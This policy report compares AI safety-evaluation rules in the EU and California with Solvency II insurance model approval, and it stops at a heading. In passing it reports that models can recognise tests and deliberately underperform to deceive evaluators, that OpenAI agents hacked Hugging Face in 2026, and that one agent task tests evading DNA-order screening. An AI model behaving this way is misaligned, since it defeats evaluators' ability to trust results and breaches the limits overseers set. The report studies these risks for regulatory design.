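# Should regulators require AI developers to use several different safety-evaluation methods? The lesson of Solvency II

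## What does the question ask, and what must a reader know first?

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments rely partly on the results when deciding on release. Much of this testing is voluntary, but a few governments have begun to require parts of it by law, and such a law has to specify which tests count. If a regulator accepts only one test, any error in it affects every developer. Researchers have made a similar complaint about Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, which came into force in 2016. They argue that the approval of risk models left insurers relying on too few of them. The question is whether AI regulators should learn from this and require several different methods.

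### A test with a blind spot

Suppose a regulator certifies a written virology exam as the test of whether an AI model could help someone make a dangerous virus. A model passes if it scores below the average human expert. Five developers submit models, and all five pass and go on sale. But the exam consists of separate questions with fixed answers, so it cannot measure whether a model can complete a long task with software tools, such as finding sequences, running a design program and fixing errors. If all five models are mediocre at exams but good at long tasks, the regulator has approved five dangerous models. Testing a sixth developer's model with the same exam would not expose the problem, because the flaw is in the exam.

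The regulator and the pass mark are invented, but developers do rely on common tests. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited evaluations by SecureBio, the biosecurity group where both work, in documents for major releases. They also say it is an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biological testing and found that the same three public question sets appeared most often, though no law had required developers to use them. Most of the testing was done on a computer, and it barely covered how an attacker would get access to a laboratory.

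### Four kinds of safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has a dangerous capability or tendency, or whether its safeguards hold. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, distinguish what a model could do in the world from what it would do. An evaluation can be informative about only one of these. Four kinds of evaluation matter most for the rest of this report.

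The written exam in the example stands for a benchmark, the field's term for a question set. One benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory problems, many with images, and its makers developed it with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Evaluators can rerun it on every new model. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's flagship model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, so the invented pass mark above would stop it by a wide margin.

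In an agent task, evaluators give the model a goal and software tools and see how far it gets on its own. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes one it built with SecureBio, in which the model must recreate a published biological AI tool from limited information. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than the published baseline in some cases.

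In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and probe a model for weaknesses, for instance by rewording a forbidden request until the model answers it. Unlike a fixed set of questions, red teams can adapt to the system they are testing. However, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that red teams usually stop once harmful content appears and rarely check what a motivated person could have found with an ordinary web search.

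A human uplift study makes that comparison. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus leading AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Such studies are slow and expensive. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

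### Misses and false alarms

An evaluation can err by passing a dangerous system, which is called a miss, or by failing a safe one, which is called a false alarm.

A test can miss a danger because it doesn't cover it, as in the virology example, or because the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. False alarms can occur when the exam, or something close to it, was in the model's training data, so the score overstates what the model can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes this problem. Too small a sample can produce either error.

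It is often hard to tell which error has occurred. METR recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. That summer the laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices. Taken at face value, that result means a regulator who used the question set to judge the danger from novices would have raised a false alarm about all the leading models at once.

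But this result is hard to take at face value. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could not exclude a doubling of the success rate. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that 27 of the 77 people in the AI group had used the wrong DNA fragments in a cloning task. The models in the study often gave bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. A regulator who certified this year's models as safe because of the 2025 trial could therefore miss a real danger.

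Misses and false alarms also have different consequences. A miss allows a dangerous system into use, while a false alarm delays a useful one or leads its developer to add safeguards that block legitimate scientists. A shared error is a mistake that several methods, or several firms using one method, make on the same case. It can be a miss or a false alarm.

### How a risk model sets an insurer's capital

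An insurer that covers houses against windstorms cannot learn much about the worst storms from its own claims because those storms are too rare. Instead, it uses a catastrophe risk model, usually one licensed from a specialist company (a "vendor model"). The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by Oxford academics and insurance professionals, describes the inputs and outputs of these models.

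The insurer supplies the address of each building, the sum insured and the deductible. The model contains probabilities for how often, where and how hard storms strike, and damage functions that convert a storm's force into a loss on a given building. The software then simulates many possible years and adds up the insurer's losses in each. The output is a curve that gives the probability that a year's losses will exceed any given amount.

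To get from the curve to a capital figure, one looks for the loss *L* at which

P(loss in a year > *L*) = 1/200.

With 10,000 simulated years, *L* is the amount that losses exceed in only 50 of them. Solvency II applies the same standard to the insurer as a whole. The insurer must hold enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss, meaning one with a half-percent chance of occurring in any one year. Some insurers calculate this requirement with an internal model, which is their own risk model that the supervisor has approved. The catastrophe model's results feed into it. Other insurers use the standard formula, which the rules prescribe.

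Suppose, for example, that the storm model gives €300 million and the true figure is €450 million. The insurer then holds too little capital for storms, and so does any other insurer that uses the model's estimate. They may not find out for decades. The working party says that ordinary experience gives people little reason to doubt models of very rare events.

### The analogy in three steps

Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2021), in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, gave the complaint about Solvency II its first systematic treatment. Insurers may use only certified models, they argue, so a few companies have come to supply them all, and the whole industry is exposed to those companies' errors. INET Oxford, the institute behind the project, warned that insurers may "rise and fall in tandem". The researchers supported the argument with a computer simulation of competing insurers. Carried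 over to AI, it has three steps:

1. Certification narrows the range of methods in use.
2. Everyone who uses a method shares its errors.
3. Shared errors make firms fail together.

Each of these can be true or false whatever the others are.

The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party thinks that supervisors' approval could narrow the range of approaches, but it also points to an economic cause: a catastrophe model takes a large investment to build, and one vendor can then serve many insurers. That would push insurers towards the same few suppliers under any law. Ho and Berg found that AI developers settled on common question sets without any certification.

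Two companies that nominally use the same method may still make different errors. Insurers can adjust a vendor model to their own business. In AI, the error may depend on which model is being tested. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that simple statistical shortcuts are enough to solve some tests built on genetic sequences, so the same test can be meaningful for one model and trivial for another. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, warns that small differences in the wording of a prompt can produce large differences in scores.

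A shared error does not always cause firms to fail together. Two insurers with the same faulty storm model will not fail in the same year if they insure different coasts, or if one of them has spare capital. A dangerous ability that evaluators missed does harm only if somebody exploits it and the remaining safeguards fail. When insurers fail at the same time, there may be no healthy rival left to take over their customers. It is less clear what simultaneous failure adds to the harm from AI, because one undetected dangerous model might do terrible damage by itself, even if every other model is safe.

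Even if certification does not narrow the range of methods firms use, there is still a case for requiring diversity, because firms that settle on one method out of habit or to save money share its errors just as surely. But the regulator could not then be blamed for the lack of diversity.

### Four rules a regulator could write

A certified method is an evaluation procedure that a regulator accepts as showing compliance. A law can use certified methods in at least four ways.

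| Rule | What it requires | How all developers could still make the same error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-method rule | Every developer uses the same certified method | The method is wrong |
| Menu rule | The regulator approves several methods and each developer picks one | They all pick the same method, or methods with the same blind spot |
| Battery rule | Several different methods test every developer's system | All the methods in the battery have the same blind spot |
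| Assignment rule | The regulator, not the developer, decides which approved method or evaluator to use | The regulator assigns everyone the same method, or methods with the same blind spot |

A call to "mandate diversity" could mean a menu rule, an assignment rule or a battery rule, which are very different laws. Under a menu rule, every developer could choose the same method from a list, whichever is cheapest or most lenient, so there might be no diversity in practice. An assignment rule removes that choice, though a developer may still face only one test. A battery rule requires every developer to go through several tests, which the developer or someone else must pay for. The likelihood of misses and false alarms under each rule depends on how the methods' errors overlap and, for a battery, on whether failing one test means failing overall.

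### Diversity of what, and between whom?

A method is a testing procedure, and an evaluator is the person or organisation that carries it out. A rule can vary one without the other. If five independent laboratories run the same virology exam, there are five evaluators but only one method, so all five will share the exam's blind spot. Adding outside evaluators does help with a different problem. Ho and Berg point out that developers arguably have a reason to test too gently or report too little, since a bad result means extra safeguards and delay, and that an outside evaluator has less of a stake in the result.

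One evaluator can also use many methods, and one method can reveal a problem that another misses. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with question sets, agent tasks, a test of whether the model refuses hazardous requests, and manual probing by virologists. One agent task involved evading the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. An early version of the model, with its external filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in that task, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. The virology exam could not have exposed this drop, because SecureBio leaves refused answers out of the exam score. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the task. With the full production safeguards on, the model had always refused them.

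The other distinction is between variety within one developer's testing and variety between developers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's own biology tests, in which GPT-6.2 predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 results that the scientists involved had not yet published. Adding it to SecureBio's exams gives OpenAI more variety within its own testing. If every developer used the same collection of tests, each would have that variety, but there would be none between developers. Five developers that each ran a single, different test would have variety between them but none within their own testing.

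Heinrich and colleagues distinguish two benefits of using several models in insurance. An insurer that combines several models can average out their inaccuracies and get a better estimate for itself. When different insurers use different models, a bad error in one model may ruin the insurers that use it and spare the rest. A rule requiring each AI developer to run several tests offers something like the first benefit. It does not make developers use different methods from one another, and the complaint about Solvency II was chiefly about the lack of such differences among insurers. Evidence that insurers are safer when they differ from one another is therefore not yet evidence for requiring each AI developer to run several tests.

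## What do AI laws and proposals certify?

Whether a law narrows the range of safety tests depends first on what it certifies. A regulator can approve a method, so that developers know which test will satisfy it. It can approve evaluators and let them choose the method. Or it can require each developer to write and follow its own safety plan. Under Solvency II, supervisors approve the risk models themselves, so the complaint about shared errors applies most strongly to AI laws that approve test methods. No law or proposal described below names a test that every developer must run. But the EU's AI Act contains a procedure that could produce such a test, and in 2026 California's legislature considered having a state commission write the standards for all auditors.

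### How the EU could end up certifying a test

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could do harm on a very large scale. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires these developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming.

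This sounds like a single-method rule, but the article does not name any protocol. One protocol is also unlikely to stay both standardised and state of the art for long. Standards are slow to write, and the 2025 laboratory trial with novices was partly out of date a year later.

Article 55 leaves the details to other documents and gives developers three ways to show that they comply:

- They can follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. The developer then gets a "presumption of conformity" for whatever obligations the standard covers.
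- Until such a standard comes out, they can rely on a code of practice.
- Otherwise, they must show the Commission that they have "alternative adequate means of compliance".

A harmonised standard is the closest thing in these laws to a certified method. Suppose a standard contained a virology exam and a pass mark. A developer could legally use a different test, but would then have to persuade the Commission that the test was adequate, so most developers would probably run the exam. An insurer under Solvency II has a similar choice between the standard formula and an internal model.

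However, standardisation threatens the diversity of evaluations only if the standard dictates which test to use. A standard could instead set rules of good practice for any evaluation, such as how many attempts to give the model or how to report uncertainty, and let developers choose the test. It could even require several kinds of test.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, along with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations.

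Signatories agree to use methods that suit the model and the risk, but the chapter does not approve any particular test. Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, agent tasks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations. The full list covers every kind of evaluation discussed so far, but because these are only examples, a developer does not break the Code just by leaving some out.

Two requirements are firmer. Evaluations must "include open-ended testing", which means looking for unexpected behaviour as well as scoring answers to fixed questions. Developers must also test whether their safeguards work, including under attack, to the extent that their case for releasing the model depends on them. Together these requirements are a weak battery rule, since a developer could not meet them with fixed questions alone.

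Open-ended testing under the Code might have caught the five dangerous models in the virology example, if somebody had thought to try a long task. The Code's rules on elicitation, which means bringing out the best a model can do, would probably have helped more. Developers must test a model with the kind of tools its users will have and be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the likely attackers. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly. These rules improve each test rather than adding more tests. That matters because a model that recognises tests could hold back on both an exam and an agent task, and adding a third method might not help.

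The Code also requires the developer to select independent outsiders with relevant expertise to evaluate its model. The developer can skip this evaluation if it searches properly, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. It is also exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

This second exemption could pass an error from one model to the next. To use it, a developer must not expect the new model to pose a materially different danger, or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on certain light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk. The reference model can be one that went through the full assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code came out, provided there is no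 other good reason to think it unsafe.

Suppose that the evaluators of the reference model missed a danger that the benchmarks do not measure. A new model with the same dangerous ability gets similar scores, so its developer can skip the outside evaluation that might have found it. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, and if the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped. But the reference model will not lose its status over the missed danger until somebody discovers it.

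Other parts of the Code may push developers towards the same methods. Its recitals recommend "collaborative efficiency", including sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Sharing saves money but also spreads any errors. The Code also requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. By that definition, copying a rival's test is not enough, but in practice the easiest way to argue that a test is state of the art may be to point out that the other leading developers use it.

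### When the Commission does the testing

Under the Code, developers choose the tests, but the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Article 92 of the Act, which allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, is the closest that EU law comes to an assignment rule.

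The Commission could use these powers to catch errors that developers share, if it runs tests that the developers have not. Rerunning the developers' own tests would reveal cheating or careless work, but not dangers that those tests miss. Signatories to the Code must send the Commission's AI Office all the relevant evaluation results, with an account of how they ran each test and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The office can therefore compare developers and notice if none of them has tested for a certain danger.

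The AI Office may not have enough staff to do much about this. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office has begun by asking for documents, and made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

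### California certifies the evaluator

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, takes a different approach. By 2028, a state agency must set the requirements for becoming an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risk. Each applicant tells the agency which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. Two applicants could therefore propose entirely different tests, and the state could designate both. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text and the earlier versions.

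Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire an IVO. It therefore resembles a menu rule that also lets developers choose none of the options.

Earlier versions of the bill were quite different. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists eight rounds of amendments. McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep records, and replaced the text with an AI proposal a month later.

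| Version | Who would set the requirements | What a developer would gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Private bodies designated by the Attorney General, which would certify AI models | A defence to liability if a certified model injured someone or damaged property |
| May 2025 | The same private bodies | A presumption in court that the developer had taken reasonable care |
| January 2026 | IVOs designated by a new state commission, each following its own plan | No special legal protection |
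| June 2026 | The commission, which would write standards for all auditors | No special legal protection |
| Final law | IVOs, which propose their own methods | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit |

The 2025 versions did not prescribe evaluation methods. Legal protection would have been the same whichever private body certified the model, so developers would have had a reason to choose the one that was cheapest or easiest to satisfy. If most had chosen the same body, they would have shared its mistakes. People harmed by a dangerous model that the body had certified would also have found it harder to win in court.

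The June version would have moved the risk to the commission, which was to publish minimum standards for complying with state law and "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond the minimum. Outside experts could have proposed advanced standards, but the commission would have decided which to accept. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) called that version's IVOs "effectively super-auditors". Auditors might still have measured the same thing in different ways, but more precise criteria from the commission would have left them less room to do so. If the criteria had left out a danger, every auditor who kept to them could have missed it.

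In August the legislature dropped both the commission and its standards, but some pressure towards uniformity remains. The agency must align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable, and an audit counts as relevant in court if it follows a standard "identified under this chapter". Lawyers may well advise developers to use an identified standard rather than an unfamiliar test, even if the unfamiliar test is better.

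Designating evaluators also does not ensure that their methods are independent. Under SB 813, an IVO may take payment from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An evaluator can also depend on the developer's technology. An article that Senator Jerry McNerney's office posted as *California is deciding who may verify AI* describes METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and the model it used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. If models in that family tend to overlook the same things, an investigation that relies on one of the models could overlook those things too.

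### An audit is not a safety evaluation

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that, starting in 2029, the law requires anyone conducting a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the state. Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law.

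That is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised, that qualified staff checked the results and that the right manager approved the release, even if the tests missed a danger. An earlier draft of SB 813 came closer to safety evaluation because it defined the audit as a check on whether the system met minimum safety requirements. The legislature removed that wording in August 2026. IVOs can still assess risk directly, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to do so.

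AB 1405 also does more than SB 813 to encourage common methods. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. A new method cannot be widely recognised yet, so an auditor who finds a flaw in the accepted procedure and devises a better one is in a harder legal position than one who keeps to the accepted procedure. The rule does allow auditors to depart from a standard that is not appropriate to the system under audit.

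The law does, however, include a useful safeguard by requiring auditors to give the state a description of their procedure, including the standards they apply and their grounds for claiming that it is accurate. The state will publish this information, apart from trade secrets, so anyone will be able to see whether every auditor relies on the same standard. Each audit report must also describe what the auditor could not assess, though only the developer is certain to receive the report.

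The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua, it objected that California would add to fragmentation by creating its own auditing and standards regime while national and international standards were still in development. Different rules in different places raise software companies' costs, but they can also limit shared errors if they lead to different tests. OpenAI supported both bills and called for mandatory national requirements.

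### Laws that rely on developers' own plans

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing severe risks. It does not certify a method or an evaluator. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the developer decides what to test and how. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that because companies have much of the expertise, the state lets them design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies power to check it. The paper adds that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois, where the bill is SB 315.

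Such laws leave developers free to test in different ways, but developers may not use that freedom. A company that has to write a framework will look for a model to follow. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is one, written as if by an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. METR cautions that the example may not fully comply with either and does not consider it state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

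If the Code spreads in this way, a developer that copies it will have to add open-ended testing and an outside evaluator, so its own testing may become more varied. But if every developer copies it, they will become more like one another, which was the complaint about insurers under Solvency II.

### Licensed regulators and outside auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further than California in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), proposing that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set the required outcomes, such as an acceptable level of risk, and every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete for customers and choose their own methods. The government would check whether each regulator achieved these outcomes, and could withdraw the licence of any that did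 not.

Competition would give these regulators a reason to invent better or cheaper tests, but also a reason to be lenient. The government's check on outcomes is supposed to prevent leniency. This could work for common harms. If one regulator's customers had twice as many data leaks as another's, the government would find out quickly. It is much harder for a rare catastrophe, because a careless regulator's record looks as good as a careful one's until the catastrophe happens. The government would need some other way to compare regulators, and the obvious one is its own test. If it judged them all by the same test, they would have good reason to build their methods around it, and the government would have unintentionally reintroduced a certified method.

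Under the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a US bill, the federal government would license IVOs. Whether IVOs could choose their own evaluation methods would depend on the licence conditions.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed requiring developers to engage "at least one" qualified independent evaluator, according to extracts in the Assembly Committee's analysis. The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and would publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He argued that regulators should be able to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards.

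The extracts do not prescribe any methods, and a single evaluator with a single method would satisfy the "at least one" requirement. An evaluator that only reviewed the developer's report would be relying on the developer's own tests and could easily miss the same problems. It might find those problems if it used its access to run different tests on the model. Its freedom to publish could also help other companies, because they could learn of flaws it found in tests they use too.

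The White House Accord, a set of commitments that companies made to the Trump administration in September 2026, is vaguer. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The published commitments do not specify what the auditors should test, and they do not prevent all six companies from hiring the same firm.

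### Where methods could converge

| Regime | What it fixes | Who chooses the tests | What could make methods converge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The method, if a harmonised standard names one | The developer | The presumption of conformity |
| EU Code of Practice | Some kinds of testing, and their quality | The developer and its outside evaluator | Shared tools and imitation |
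| SB 53 | The developer's duty to follow its own framework | The developer | Copied frameworks |
| SB 813 | The evaluator, if a developer hires one | The IVO | Too few IVOs, or identified standards |
| AB 1405 | The auditor | The auditor, within recognised standards | The duty to follow those standards |
| Regulatory markets | The outcome and the licensed regulator | The private regulator | One popular regulator, or a common government test |
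| Anthropic's framework | The duty to use an independent evaluator | The developer and the evaluator | Too few evaluators |
| White House Accord | Nothing binding | The companies and their auditors | A shared auditor |

Two of these could narrow the range of methods by force of law. The EU's harmonised standards would have the stronger effect, because they would apply to evaluations of the models themselves and reward developers who comply. AB 1405 is weaker because it covers audits of internal controls and takes effect only in 2029.

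Under the other regimes, any convergence on the same methods would come from imitation or from having few evaluators. A law that certifies evaluators can preserve a variety of methods only if several evaluators work differently. If California designated only SecureBio, whose evaluations the leading developers already cite, and one or two similar groups, developers might end up with much the same tests as under a single certified method.

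California's SB 53 and SB 813 leave the choice of methods most open, but that alone will not make developers use different ones. Before SB 813 became law or the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, developers had settled on the common question sets that Ho and Berg found.

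## Did Solvency II make insurers depend on a few risk models?

The evidence mostly suggests that insurers came to share a few risk models without being made to, as AI developers did with question sets. If so, Solvency II is not good evidence that certification narrows the range of methods, though it may still show that having few methods is dangerous. Supervisors approve each insurer's own model and keep no list of permitted vendors. In Bermuda, where the regulator surveys vendor use every year, insurers were already dropping vendors before Solvency II took effect. The approval process may have pushed insurers further toward the same models by making unusual ones expensive to build and hard to defend, but there is no good measurement of how much.

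### What supervisors approve

Insurers that use the standard formula need no approved model, so Heinrich and colleagues oversimplify when they say that insurers may use only certified models. The formula covers seven categories of risk and 22 sub-categories, according to Chaplin in *The Standard Formula*, a guide from the law firm Skadden. An insurer that finds the formula a poor fit can apply to replace all of it with a full internal model, or to replace one part, such as the part for storms, with a partial model.

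Article 112 of the Solvency II Directive makes this subject to the supervisor's approval. The supervisor has six months to decide once the application is complete, but Chaplin says that the whole process is likely to take up to a year and that submissions typically run to thousands of pages. The insurer has to meet these requirements:

| Article | What the insurer must show |
| --- | --- |
| 120 (use test) | It relies on the model to run the business as well as to calculate capital |
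| 121 (statistical quality) | The methods are sound, the data are accurate and current, and the model covers every material risk |
| 122 (calibration) | The resulting capital protects policyholders as well as the once-in-200-years standard would |
| 123 (profit and loss attribution) | It checks each year where its profits and losses came from |
| 124 (validation) | It tests the model regularly, including against experience |
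| 125 (documentation) | It has written down how the model works and where it fails |
| 126 (external models) | Anything it takes from a third party meets the same requirements |

An insurer that uses a third party's model must still meet all the requirements in Articles 120 to 125, under Article 126 as reproduced in EIOPA's *External models and data*. (EIOPA is the EU authority that coordinates national insurance supervisors.) The insurer must also be able to give its supervisor details of the vendor's model. *Eiopa warns on use of external data in internal capital models* reports that an insurer that can't do so risks rejection, even if its contract with the vendor has a confidentiality clause. *EU Risk-Focused Framework of Insurance Supervision Around Data and Models* (Hamer, 2024) adds that supervisors can inspect vendors on site.

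So supervisors do not certify a vendor model for every insurer that uses it. Two insurers could license the same storm model and only one might win approval, because the other had not shown that the model suited its business. One approval may still make the next easier. EIOPA (2025) notes that when supervisors decide jointly on a group's internal model, the decision can set a market precedent that is harder to challenge later.

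Many insurers never seek approval for an internal model. According to EIOPA, groups with a full or partial internal model write about 53% of premiums in the European Economic Area. Supervisors have approved such models in 16 of the 27 member states. The other groups use the standard formula. They may well use vendor models to set prices, but the approval of internal models cannot be the direct reason they do so.

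The standard formula is much closer to a single-method rule than any vendor's model. Insurance Europe's *Internal models* (2018), which presents the views of seven large reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), gives an example. Motor insurers' results have historically been much more volatile in the UK than in Germany, but the formula used one volatility figure for every country. A figure that suits German insurers is too low for British ones, and every British motor insurer using the formula would share that error. The reinsurers were defending their right to use internal models, but their criticism is reasonable.

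### Why approval could still favour a few vendors

Chaplin says an internal model typically costs tens of millions to build even for a mid-sized insurer, and hundreds of millions for a large one. The savings from using one can also disappear, because supervisors tend to use the approval process to insist on more cautious assumptions. Insurers therefore have good reason to buy the storm model instead of building it. Hamer says that many internal models covering catastrophes use vendors' intellectual property. Some insurers license a vendor's model and adapt it to their business, while others buy only parts of the calculation from a broker, such as a set of storm scenarios.

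The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party grew out of a collaboration between the insurer Amlin and Oxford researchers, including some at the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2015 it described how approving models could itself discourage variety. Supervisors might check a model more closely for mistakes if it does not fit their expectations, which the working party calls "asymmetrical error checking". The documentation rules make it harder to rely on expert judgement when there is little written evidence for it, and so slow down new approaches. An insurer that must run its business on the approved model also has less room to rely on a second one, which could reduce variety within each insurer even if different insurers chose different models.

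The working party also describes a pressure to conform that would exist even without a regulator. Consultants publish surveys of what insurers assume about extreme losses, so a model builder can easily see what other insurers assume. The builder gains little from a model that looks different, whether it needs approval from a supervisor or only from the company's managers.

Some people in the industry had already complained. In *Solvency II modelling could cause systemic risk, industry warns*, Lex Baugh, then chief executive of the insurer Chartis Europe, compares the models insurers were building for Solvency II with those behind the financial crisis, and says there are "basically three suppliers to the market". All three, RMS, AIR and EQECAT, had staff on the working party, so its members knew the market well. But these were warnings about what could happen, and the working party did not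 measure whether approval had changed which models insurers used.

### What insurers in Bermuda use

Heinrich and colleagues rely on figures from Bermuda, a centre for reinsurance against natural catastrophes. Its regulator, the Bermuda Monetary Authority, asks large commercial insurers which vendors' models they use when they add up their exposure to catastrophes. The earlier figures below come from the regulator's *Catastrophe Risk in Bermuda* (2016) and the table that Heinrich and colleagues compiled, and the later ones come from its *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025).

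| Share of insurers using | 2011 | 2015 | 2017 | 2020 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vendor | 39.4% | 48.5% | 59.4% | 71.4% | 86.7% |
| – only RMS | 33.3% | 39.4% | 40.5% | 34.3% | 36.7% |
| – only AIR | 6.1% | 9.1% | 18.9% | 37.1% | 50.0% |
| Two vendors | 39.4% | 45.5% | 40.5% | 28.6% | 13.3% |
| Three vendors | 21.2% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 2011 most of these insurers used at least two vendors, and by 2024 only about one in eight did. In 2023, 30.3% still used two, so more than a third of the decline since 2011 happened in a single year. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 30 insurers, in which case a handful of companies changing their practice could account for the one-year drop.

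Heinrich and colleagues describe the figures up to 2017 as showing low and declining diversity. This is true within each insurer, but diversity between insurers increased. In 2011, 94% of the insurers used RMS, alone or with another model, so an error in RMS's model would have affected almost all of them. By 2024 only half used it. The chance that two of these insurers picked at random had no vendor in common rose from under 5% in 2011 to about 16% in 2017 and about 38% in 2024.

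Whether this is an improvement depends on which matters more, a better estimate for each insurer or fewer insurers making the same error. Critics of Solvency II complained mainly about shared errors, and on that point the Bermuda figures are more encouraging than they look. But the figures count a giant reinsurer and a much smaller insurer equally, so if the largest companies all used AIR, the market would be less diverse than the table suggests.

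The survey may also overstate how much insurers depend on vendors. The table leaves out catastrophe models that insurers built themselves. In 2024, 41.3% had built one, up from 34.3% in 2011. The Bermuda Monetary Authority says that insurers are more likely to build their own if they have specialised business that the vendors don't cover. Insurers also license models that they don't use to add up their exposure. About 35% licensed both AIR and RMS in 2024, so some of those using one vendor could still check its results against the other's.

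On the other hand, using two vendors does not guarantee two independent estimates of risk. The North Atlantic has been in a warm phase since the mid-1990s, and warm water tends to bring more severe hurricanes. An insurer can base its assumed hurricane frequency on recent conditions, known as the near-term view, or on a long-term rate. In 2024, 73.9% of insurers chose the near-term view, close to the 74.3% reported for 2016 in the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk in Bermuda* (2017). If the near-term view is wrong, insurers that take it will make the same mistake with either vendor's software.

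### Could Solvency II have caused the trend?

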